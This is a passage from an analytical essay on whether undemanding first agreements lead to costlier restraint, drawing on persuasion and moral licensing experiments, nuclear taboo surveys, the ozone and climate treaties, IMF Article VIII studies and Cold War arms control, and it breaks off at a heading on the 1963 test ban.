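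Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments, put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. An effect of that size would have raised agreement in the cupboard experiment from 22 per cent to about 35. The technique worked only when the requests were for a good cause. The delay between the requests made no difference, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes a treaty will have effects years later. It did matter whether people received an incentive for the first favour. The usual explanation is that people infer their attitudes from what they have done, and someone who was paid can attribute the favour to the money. A government that joins an undemanding ban in return for aid might likewise learn little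 about its own commitment to restraint.

The newest meta-analysis is somewhat more favourable. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 37 results from foot-in-the-door experiments with charitable or helpful requests. On average, the small request increased later helping by 0.44 standard deviations, enough to raise a helping rate of 22 per cent to about 39 per cent. Their statistical checks found no sign that disappointing results were missing. However, they obtained unpublished results only from other kinds of study, and half of the 37 results came from samples of 74 people or fewer.

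*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes less successful attempts to repeat the original experiment directly, in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The small request worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People had also become less willing to comply in general.

The effect is probably real, then, but modest, and it varies with time and place. The experiments also ask for less than costly restraint does. The larger request usually takes an afternoon or some money, and agreeing to it doesn't make the person vulnerable to a rival. Ferguson and colleagues excluded decisions by organisations and experiments that measured the second act in a separate session. Their average therefore describes what individuals do shortly after a first good deed, whereas a government might face the harder decision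 decades later, with different people in office.

### A good deed as an excuse

Moral licensing is the opposite tendency, in which a good deed makes a later lapse more likely. In a 2001 experiment, Monin and Miller gave people a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those who rejected them were then more likely to favour a white or male candidate in a hypothetical hiring decision. If governments behaved similarly, a state that had given up a useless weapon might be more willing to build a dangerous one.

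This evidence has held up badly. The original effect was 0.87 standard deviations, but Ferguson and colleagues report that a replication with more than 3,000 participants across many laboratories found 0.15. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated a different experiment, in which people had given less to charity after writing about their own good qualities. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, found the effect. According to *Licensing via Credentials*, earlier meta-analyses put licensing at between 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.18 by one method and slightly below zero by another.

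Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer an explanation for the failed replications. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared people who were observed with people who were not. After correction for publication bias, licensing disappeared among unobserved participants but remained at about half a standard deviation among those who knew that others could see what they did. On this account, a good deed improves people's reputation, and they then risk a little of it by behaving worse. Many of the failed replications took place online, where participants had no audience.

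Governments sign treaties publicly, so the observed condition is the relevant one for them. But that estimate comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and its uncertainty range runs from 0 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues also don't expect large lapses, such as a person giving to charity and then stealing a car. If licensing does occur between states, a state would more plausibly submit a declaration late or cooperate grudgingly with an inspection than start a secret weapons programme.

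### Support for a carbon tax when an easier policy is on offer

Experiments support displacement more strongly in people's choices between policies than in their private conduct. In 2019, three American researchers published six experiments on two ways of cutting carbon emissions. One was a tax of $40 a ton. The other was a "nudge" requiring electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. The nudge costs people almost nothing and would cut emissions much less than the tax.

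Some participants could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, even though participants could choose both. Later experiments presented the two policies one after the other and varied the order.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for tax alone or asked about first | Support for tax with nudge available or asked about first |
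|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repetition | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repetition stressing the tax's cost to households | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green-energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge, on retirement saving | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of questions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Neither repetition was statistically significant on its own, but the average effect across all the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.37. In a similar experiment on pensions, a savings nudge lowered support for expanding social security from 59 to 41 per cent.

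If support for the carbon tax had fallen because people felt virtuous after supporting one public-spirited policy, the unrelated retirement nudge should have lowered it too. It had no effect, so the green nudge more likely made climate change look like a problem that people could solve cheaply. Participants did rate the green nudge as at least as effective as the tax.

In the final experiment, either of two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when participants considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. Telling participants that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions raised support for the tax to 72 per cent, and telling them that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised it to 73 per cent. Neither message reduced support for the nudge, and neither did considering the tax first.

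This suggests that saying plainly how little undemanding agreements on weapons or AI achieve is a practical safeguard. Leaders who want credit for a treaty have a motive not to say this, so campaigners and opposition politicians may have to.

Of the participants in these experiments, the graduates were the most like real government decision-makers. More than half had held a job in which they influenced public policy, and the nudge reduced their support for the tax too. Still, they were answering hypothetical questions alone, within a few minutes. A real nudge might create companies and officials with an interest in going further, which an experiment this short can't detect. The results are therefore good evidence that a cheap policy can reduce support for a costlier one at the moment people choose, but they don't show what happens after people have lived with the cheap policy for ten years.

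### Public support for using nuclear weapons

The taboo channel needs a different kind of test. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out that changing the advantages and drawbacks of breaking a taboo shouldn't easily change people's belief that breaking it is wrong. An experimenter can therefore raise the weapon's usefulness (V in the condition V ≤ pR + B) and see whether support for using it rises.

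*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports a survey experiment with about 750 Americans. Participants read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear attack always had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version of the story.

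About 19 per cent of participants preferred the nuclear attack when both attacks were equally likely to work, and about 51 per cent preferred it when it was twice as likely to work. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and decides mainly by military usefulness. Those who opposed a nuclear attack mostly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. In the condition's terms, this is a fear of losing R, the rival's restraint, and people can hold it without believing that nuclear use is wrong in itself.

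The same figures can also be read as evidence of a taboo. When the two attacks were equally effective, four in five participants avoided the nuclear one, which someone with no aversion would have had no reason to do. Almost half still rejected it when the conventional attack would probably fail and leave al-Qaeda with a bomb. The typical participant would therefore accept roughly a 45-point drop in the chance of success to avoid using a nuclear weapon. That is a substantial aversion, whether it comes from morality or from fear of the precedent, but a large enough military advantage would outweigh it.

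In 2017, Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test, modelled on President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. In their scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and can either invade, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb a city to force a surrender. A little over half of the American participants preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and just under half still preferred it when it would kill 2 million. About two thirds preferred a conventional bombing raid that would also kill 100,000, so using a nuclear bomb instead lowered support by only about 11 points.

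Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill later ran similar surveys in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that the American public was not exceptionally hawkish. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India to test whether they would at least condemn nuclear use by other countries, varying which country used the weapon. American officials had long expected such condemnation. NSC-68, an influential policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. According to an account of the experiments in Lawfare, people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country no less than use by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent were in favour, even when a foreign government was responsible.

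This suggests that using a nuclear weapon might damage a government's reputation among friendly countries less than NSC-68 predicted. However, none of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, so participants didn't have to consider retaliation. The results are therefore weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers, where fear of a nuclear reply would restrain even people who felt no moral objection.

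People's answers also don't follow a single rule. Researchers who began running variations on the Iran scenario in 2019 found that preferences depended heavily on context, political identity and how much people wanted to punish the enemy. They warn against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would be more predictable.

### From respondents to governments

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional scenarios leave out real political stakes. Their own experiment, conducted during the polarised campaign before the 2016 American presidential election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. In real politics, people hear a proposal to use nuclear weapons from a leader they like or dislike, and opponents, generals and allied governments quickly join the argument. A participant reading an invented news story hears none of this. The scenarios also provide exact odds of success,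 which no general could honestly give a president.

A deeper objection is that a taboo may not need mass support to restrain governments. In Nina Tannenwald's account of American non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945, which did much to establish the idea of a nuclear taboo, domestic public opinion is only one of several influences, along with foreign opinion and leaders' own moral convictions. The taboo can also restrain officials who resent it. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that the administration had to find a way to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons. He evidently saw it as a real obstacle, though he didn't share it.

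Over time, such a taboo can become part of how a government works. Armed forces keep nuclear weapons under separate custody and require special authority to use them, and lawyers review the plans. An officer who proposed a nuclear strike in a small war would face all of these checks, whatever voters thought. Leaders may also misjudge the public, and the reaction they expect is what restrains them. If a president believes nuclear use would bring worldwide disgrace, the penalty B is high for that president, even if Schwartz's surveys suggest the disgrace would be milder.

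Some evidence suggests that leaders and the public differ. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied the records of war games that American policymakers played during the Cold War and found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But war games are hypothetical too, and officials know more than the public about escalation and about what conventional weapons can do, so they might hold back for practical reasons even if they felt no taboo.

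*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that the whole survey literature lumps together causes with different implications by sorting every motive into "rational" or "normative". A government might refrain from using nuclear weapons because they do too much damage for the purpose, because its threats to use them aren't credible, or because it thinks using them is wrong. The distinction matters for precise, low-yield nuclear weapons, in which governments are now investing more. These weapons could make nuclear use more likely if excessive damage has been the main restraint, since using them has fewer drawbacks and supposedly spares more civilians, but they should make little difference if the main restraint has been a taboo.

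The surveys are therefore strongest as evidence against one version of the taboo channel, in which ordinary people find a weapon so repugnant that no government could use it. They don't rule out the version in which the taboo works through officials and procedures. So public disgust would do little to protect a ban on an unwanted technology if that technology later became valuable. The ban would need to change military training, legal review and careers while it was still easy to keep, but officials have little reason to change any of these for a technology that no army plans to use.

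## Environmental treaties that began with weak obligations

Laboratory games end within hours, but environmental treaties can be followed for decades. Many began with weak obligations. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that did not limit any chemicals. Two years later many of them agreed to halve their use of the most damaging ones, and by 1992 they had agreed to stop using them almost entirely. Other treaties that began equally weak never grew stronger. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which outcome is typical and why some treaties grow stronger while others don't.

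### Two ways to start small

Governments that cannot all agree on a strong treaty can start small in two ways. They can write a weak treaty that nearly every country will join and try to strengthen it later, or the most eager governments can write a strict treaty among themselves and admit others as they become willing. The stepping-stone view is about the first approach, because only that one begins with weak obligations.

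Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls scholars "transformationalists" if they prefer weak, inclusive treaties because they think membership changes what governments want. They argue that officials who meet regularly to discuss a problem learn more about it and gradually come to favour stronger action. Downs draws four design rules from their writings. Nearly every country should belong, including those that care least about the problem. The first obligations should be soft, with few targets or deadlines. Decisions should need almost unanimous support, so that no member fears others will impose a heavier burden on it. Members should respond to failures with negotiation rather than punishment, since threats would spoil the discussions that are supposed to change minds. Some transformationalists want to drop the word "noncompliance".

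The managerial school explains why states might keep a treaty without the threat of punishment. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties, and argue that many breaches are not deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the required changes may take longer than expected. Managerialists therefore recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each member is doing. Chayes and Chayes say that no data can settle whether their starting assumption is right, or the opposite assumption that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

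The managerial school in effect blames most treaty breaches on a lack of capacity. Downs replies that governments partly choose their capacity. They decide how many inspectors to hire, and they often hire more after a scandal. They also write vague clauses on purpose when they can't agree on clear ones. Downs expects attempts to clarify these clauses to stall on the same disagreement, whereas governments would quickly fix a clause that was vague by mistake once it caused trouble. Helping countries that fall short can also lead to more breaches, because other governments may conclude that they would benefit from falling short too.

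Downs also doubts that membership changes what governments want. News about an environmental problem reaches non-members too, through the press and campaigners. Long negotiations, such as those between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, often change nobody's mind. He gives more weight to prices and technology. For example, the commission that regulated pollution in the north-east Atlantic found it much easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids once companies had developed water-based ones.

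### An orchestra that plays easy pieces

Managerialists argue that enforcement is unimportant because compliance with treaties is high even though governments rarely punish breaches. Downs and colleagues accept both facts but reject the conclusion. They compare the managerialists to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have avoided embarrassment by switching to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

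Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect members to break. Most treaties therefore require little more than members would have done anyway, and members comply even if nobody would punish them for breaking the rules. Their compliance is poor evidence of how they would behave under a treaty that required a real sacrifice.

For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, according to Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). Compliance looked nearly perfect, although the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures. Chayes and Chayes mention in a note that members kept to the quotas while the whale population crashed. States can also comply by coincidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met many of their pollution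 targets because their economies had shrunk.

This argument undermines compliance rates as evidence, but it doesn't show that easy treaties fail to lead to harder ones. Years of easy obligations may prepare a treaty's members for harder ones, or the treaty may lose the members who could have met them. Finding out requires following the same treaty over time.

In the few treaties that Downs and colleagues examine, enforcement grew stronger as the treaties demanded more of governments. Under the world trade rules in force before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also made rulings and retaliation almost automatic. From 1954 to 1978, the rules on oil pollution from tankers limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. New rules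 then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners complied. By contrast, a plan to protect the Mediterranean won general support by leaving out any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

These examples fit the easy-case view's prediction that agreements become stricter only if restraint gets easier or enforcement gets stronger. Defenders of the stepping-stone view can still argue that the earlier, weaker rules helped somewhat. The body that wrote the successful tanker rules was the successor to the one that had administered the failed ones, and its members may have learned from 24 years of failure which kind of rule a port official could check.

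### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs also reports a more systematic test, in which he and two colleagues took fifty environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in national courts.

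The researchers scored each agreement on enforcement and on depth, which they estimated from how much members' behaviour had changed since signing. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, so differences in enforcement go along with a little over half of the variation in depth. Governments evidently tend to attach enforcement to the agreements that require the most of them. Downs acknowledges that this doesn't prove the enforcement is necessary. Showing that would require a good number of deep agreements without enforcement, and governments rarely write them.

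Downs then compared the two ways of starting small. Of the fifty agreements, fourteen weak ones followed all four transformationalist rules at signing, and seven strict ones began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The median strict agreement was 53 per cent deeper than the median weak one, and nearly a third of the weak ones seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after the researchers controlled for the number of members. Membership of the strict agreements also grew by 308 per cent on average, which suggests that enforcement had not permanently deterred other countries from joining.

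Downs calls the depth scores crude and the results a small first step. A figure like "53 per cent deeper" is more precise than such a scale allows. The scores also measure change from the situation at signing, so they include any improvement that a recession or cheaper technology would have brought anyway.

The growth figure is less impressive than it sounds. An agreement that starts with five members has grown by 300 per cent when it reaches twenty, but one that starts with 150 countries could not grow by even a third if every other country joined. The sample also excludes agreements that never came into force. If strict agreements more often fail to come into force, the seven that did make the strategy look better than it is.

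The objection that Downs and colleagues raised against the managerialists also applies to this comparison. A few rich countries that already want to clean up a shared river are more likely to write a strict treaty, and more likely to clean up the river without one. Their treaty would score well on depth because of who joined it.

The results are most useful as evidence against relying on weak, inclusive treaties to grow. Some of the fourteen agreements achieved something, but several did not, whatever explains the success of the other seven. The results give weaker support for starting with strict obligations. Downs limits that advice to problems on which a small group can do some good alone, as with the landmine treaty. He thinks an agreement among developing countries to ban research on missile defences would achieve almost nothing, because it would leave out the countries that matter.

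### Larger studies of environmental treaties

Later researchers have studied far more treaties, but mostly to see which countries join. One reason to start with weak obligations is the fear that a demanding treaty will attract few members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, using more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. They argue that depth, or how demanding a treaty is, has several parts that may affect membership differently. Specific obligations deterred countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance raised membership substantially. They conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

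Spilker and Koubi reached a less encouraging result with data on 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, meaning those with more binding legal features, and less likely to ratify when doing so required a large majority in the national legislature. The two studies agree that some demands discourage participation, but disagree about which ones. Neither measures whether treaties that began weak became stronger.

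An easy first step is of little use if the treaty that follows doesn't work either. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties mostly did not. The review casts doubt on the value of treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms. But an average across so many treaties can hide a few great successes, and a treaty with no measurable effect of its own might still help bring about a better one.

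Theory does not settle the choice between broad and strict treaties either. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a mathematical model in which membership can grow over time from a small start. Broad and shallow agreements in the model leave countries better off than narrow and deep ones, even though the shallow ones don't last as long. This gives some support to inclusive treaties for their own benefits, rather than as a step toward strict ones.

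### Do treaties constrain their members or only screen them?

Members of a treaty often behave better than non-members. The treaty may constrain them, or it may only screen them by attracting countries that would have behaved well anyway. The best-known attempt to separate these effects concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, for example by refusing foreign currency to importers.

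Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement closely resembles a ban that is easy to accept at first, although it does not concern the environment. The IMF usually encourages a government to accept the article only after it has removed most of its currency restrictions, so the promise requires little change at the time. The promise becomes harder to keep if the country later runs short of foreign currency and wants to restore the restrictions. A government cannot formally withdraw its acceptance, and the IMF does not directly punish governments that refuse to accept.

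von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, compared with 76 per cent for the others. But the change in behaviour came before the promise. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent starting about four years earlier. In those four years, they behaved much like countries that had already accepted it.

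An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and reserves, and found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein suspected that something unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets, led countries both to accept the article and to avoid restrictions. Correcting for this with a statistical model cut the estimate to about 13 points at most. She concluded that the promise itself did little to constrain governments.

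Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen and constrain. When promises are taken seriously, a government would be foolish to make one it didn't expect to keep, so some screening should be expected. Good behaviour before signing may even be an effect of the treaty, if governments start complying because they intend to sign. They also argue that von Stein's statistical method is unsound and that most of the gap between the two estimates comes from other choices, such as how each model handles the passage of time.

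For each of 66 countries that accepted the article, they looked for a country that did not accept it but had a similar economy and had behaved the same way over the previous four years. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after acceptance, the countries that accepted were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 to 43.1 points.

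The matching can't rule out an unmeasured difference in political will, although Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture it through indicators such as membership of the world trade system. The margin of error is wide, and the comparison covers only the first year or so after the promise. Still, this is some of the better evidence that a promise can restrain a government after it has become inconvenient. It suggests that B, the penalty for breaking one's word in the condition V ≤ pR + B, can be above zero without formal punishment. The penalty is probably small next to the value of a prized weapon. Simmons and Hopkins attribute it to reputation, and a government with a good name in financial markets has a direct interest in protecting that name.

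### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Industry used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. Chayes and Chayes trace the diplomacy to a 1975 scientific conference that the UN Environment Programme helped fund, and to a 1977 meeting in Washington that drafted a plan of action.

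Governments first restricted CFCs in aerosol sprays. The United States banned most of these uses in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. These restrictions cost little because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and many consumers had already stopped buying the sprays. The European Community did less, cutting its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 per cent and capping its CFC production capacity well above what its factories were making.

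When talks on an ozone treaty began in the 1980s, each side proposed that the rest of the world adopt the controls it already had. The North Americans and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFC aerosols, and the Europeans wanted a cap on CFC production capacity. Neither side could persuade the other, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no controls. Governments promised only to cooperate on research, share information and keep negotiating about controls.

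| Year | Step | Main obligation for rich countries | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and exchange of information | Little agreement on the science |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve use of the main CFCs by about 1998 | British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1990 | London amendments | End use of CFCs by 2000 | The largest producer, DuPont, had decided to stop making them |
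| 1992 | Copenhagen amendments | End use of CFCs by 1996 | Substitutes were arriving faster than expected |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut use of hydrofluorocarbons by 85 per cent by 2036 | Companies had developed substitutes that do less to warm the climate |

The stepping-stone view predicts this sequence, and every member state of the United Nations has joined the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. But nearly every step followed something that made restraint cheaper or more urgent. The ozone hole makes it especially hard to credit the Vienna Convention with the Montreal Protocol, because scientists reported the hole two months after governments had signed the convention and had found it without the convention's help.

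The aerosol bans may even have delayed stronger action. In the United States they relieved public pressure, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. Use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and electronics kept growing, and by the middle of the decade world production was approaching its 1974 level. The bans seem to have displaced political attention and shifted activity to uses that were still legal. But earlier restraint also produced some useful law. In 1984 an American environmental group sued the government for failing to regulate the remaining uses, relying partly on the clean air law that Congress had amended in 1977. The threat of rules that would bind only American companies gave them a reason to want international rules.

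The Montreal Protocol also broke most of the transformationalist rules. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it at first. It set precise targets and deadlines and banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. A large majority of members could vote to tighten the targets for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound even those who had voted against it. The Vienna Convention is a fair example of a weak and inclusive beginning, but the Montreal Protocol looks more like the small and strict agreements that Downs favours. The ozone treaties became strong only after a core group of governments abandoned the soft approach.

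### The treaty's machinery and the cheap substitutes

Skeptics doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that it codified cuts polluters were already willing to make, and they point out that most of the cuts came before countries had ratified it. Downs adds that American producers had quickly developed substitutes in response to the evidence of damage, which gave them a reason to lobby for a treaty that would eliminate the old products.

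An analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency in the late 1980s supports the claim that the first cuts were cheap. The agency estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would cost the United States about $21 billion over more than a century, while the benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. V in the earlier condition was therefore below zero. The United States had reason to give up CFCs whether or not anyone else did, without needing trust or fear of punishment.

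The timing of the cuts is weaker evidence. Companies that expect a ban will start to adjust before it takes effect, just as governments may have removed payment restrictions because they planned to accept Article VIII. Expected regulation also encouraged the development of substitutes. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. No company would spend heavily on a more expensive replacement while its rivals could go on selling the original. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped to make the substitutes cheaper, which in turn helped to make the treaty possible.

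The treaty's own review process probably mattered more after 1987. Governments had agreed to review the targets regularly, using reports from expert panels. One panel brought together engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who could tell negotiators which uses industry could give up and how soon. Without such a panel, each company would have had reason to exaggerate its difficulties. The engineers also took what they learned back to their own firms, and the electronics industry found that it could clean circuit boards without CFCs, or avoid cleaning them at all. An institution thus lowered the cost of restraint, a possibility usually missing from both the stepping-stone view and the easy-case view.

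Funding and trade restrictions brought in the countries that had stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. China and India refused to sign in 1987 because they expected to need CFCs for hundreds of millions of refrigerators. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, and both countries joined within about two years. This fits the finding by Bernauer and colleagues that assistance raises membership. South Korea joined in 1992, by most accounts largely to protect its exports from the trade ban. When Russia could not meet the 1996 deadline, other members paid to close its CFC factories and restricted its CFC exports.

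Compliance was later tested when the old product became tempting again. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had gone back to the CFC because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. The Montreal Protocol's own reporting system did little to detect the breach, which was found by air-sampling stations in research networks that predated the treaty. But the treaty obligation gave other governments grounds to complain and gave China a reason to act.

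The ozone treaties never required costly restraint from rich countries. Obligations became much stricter between 1985 and 1992, but the cost of meeting them fell at about the same time. For poorer countries, the fund was designed to keep the cost down, and it did. The ozone treaties show that a treaty with weak obligations can become strong, and that it can help make restraint cheaper. They don't show whether members would have continued if CFCs had become more valuable every year.

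The Kigali Amendment is better evidence that institutions built for one purpose can serve another. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) barely harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and companies had switched to them as the ozone treaties restricted CFCs and similar chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, already covered HFCs, but it set no limits for developing countries, and emissions grew quickly. The ozone treaties already had a fund, expert panels, national officials who licensed imports of similar gases, and long experience with timetables that gave poorer countries more time. With these in place, governments including those of China and India agreed to cut HFCs on a fixed schedule.

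Two sets of institutions covered HFCs, and governments accepted much firmer limits under the one with the longer record of success. The comparison isn't perfect, because almost twenty years separate the two agreements and better substitutes appeared in between. HFCs are also a small part of any economy. But negotiators reused specific mechanisms, which makes this one of the clearest cases of earlier restraint contributing to later restraint.

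### Climate treaties with the same beginning

The climate negotiators of the early 1990s copied the ozone treaties. The framework convention of 1992, like the Vienna Convention, set up meetings, reports and scientific cooperation without binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. According to *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, researchers disagree about whether agreements of this kind have improved the environment.

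The Paris Agreement of 2015 moved back towards softer obligations. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has since left the agreement twice. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* describes flexibility as the most important feature of the climate treaties and asks whether governments chose it because they were uncertain about the future. Flexibility has kept nearly every country involved, as transformationalists would hope, but after three decades of meetings governments have not accepted limits like those on CFCs.

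The ozone and climate treaties began similarly and involved many of the same governments, so the weak first step can't explain why they turned out so differently. A more likely explanation is the value of what governments had to give up. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and their customers could replace the chemicals within a decade. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and in the 1990s nobody could replace them at a similar price. Solar panels and batteries have since become far cheaper, and many countries now cut emissions partly because it saves them money. If the climate treaties grow stronger in the coming years, it will be as hard as it was with ozone to tell how much of the change came from three decades of practice and how much from falling prices.

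## Nuclear arms control from the 1959 Antarctic Treaty to arsenal cuts

Between 1959 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union went from banning weapons in Antarctica to scrapping thousands of nuclear missiles. Defenders of the stepping-stone view often cite this sequence, and at first sight it supports their view better than the climate treaties do. The superpowers gave up almost nothing under the first agreements, but the last ones made deep cuts to arsenals they had spent decades building.

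| Treaty and year of signing | What the superpowers gave up | What it was worth to them then | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Almost nothing | Inspectors could visit any station at any time |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | A moderate amount, since underground tests could replace most of them | Each side's own instruments |
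| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Little | Visits to any Moon bases, but no inspection of satellites |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor beyond 12 miles from shore | Little | Observation at sea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles | Little, because the defences worked poorly | Satellites and radar |
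| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Extra launchers for land-based long-range missiles | Little | Satellites |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Some launchers and bombers | Little | Satellites and exchanged figures |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | A substantial amount | Inspectors at bases and factories |
| START I, 1991 | About 30 per cent of delivery vehicles and 40 per cent of warheads | A substantial amount, but less as the Cold War ended | Inspectors, exchanged figures and satellites |

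### Bans on weapons nobody had deployed

Neither superpower had a military use for Antarctica in 1959. Bombs in orbit would have been less accurate, harder to control and more expensive than missiles on the ground. A launcher fixed to the ocean floor would have served the same purpose as a missile submarine, but it could not have moved.

When a use for nuclear weapons in space did appear, the wording of the Outer Space Treaty allowed it. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth in a low orbit before bringing it down. American officials accepted that this didn't break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

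Alva Myrdal, who ran Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, described the existing agreements in *New Roads to Disarmament* (1967) as "non-armament" rather than disarmament. But she praised the ban on weapons in space as one of the few cases in which governments had acted early enough to change a technology's direction. This is a strong argument for such bans, because governments can agree most easily when a weapon is worth least to them and before factories and careers depend on it.

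It is harder to know whether such a ban will hold once the weapon becomes useful, and the space ban may now face that test. Armed forces now depend on satellites, and in 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon that could destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied this but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

### The test ban of 1963

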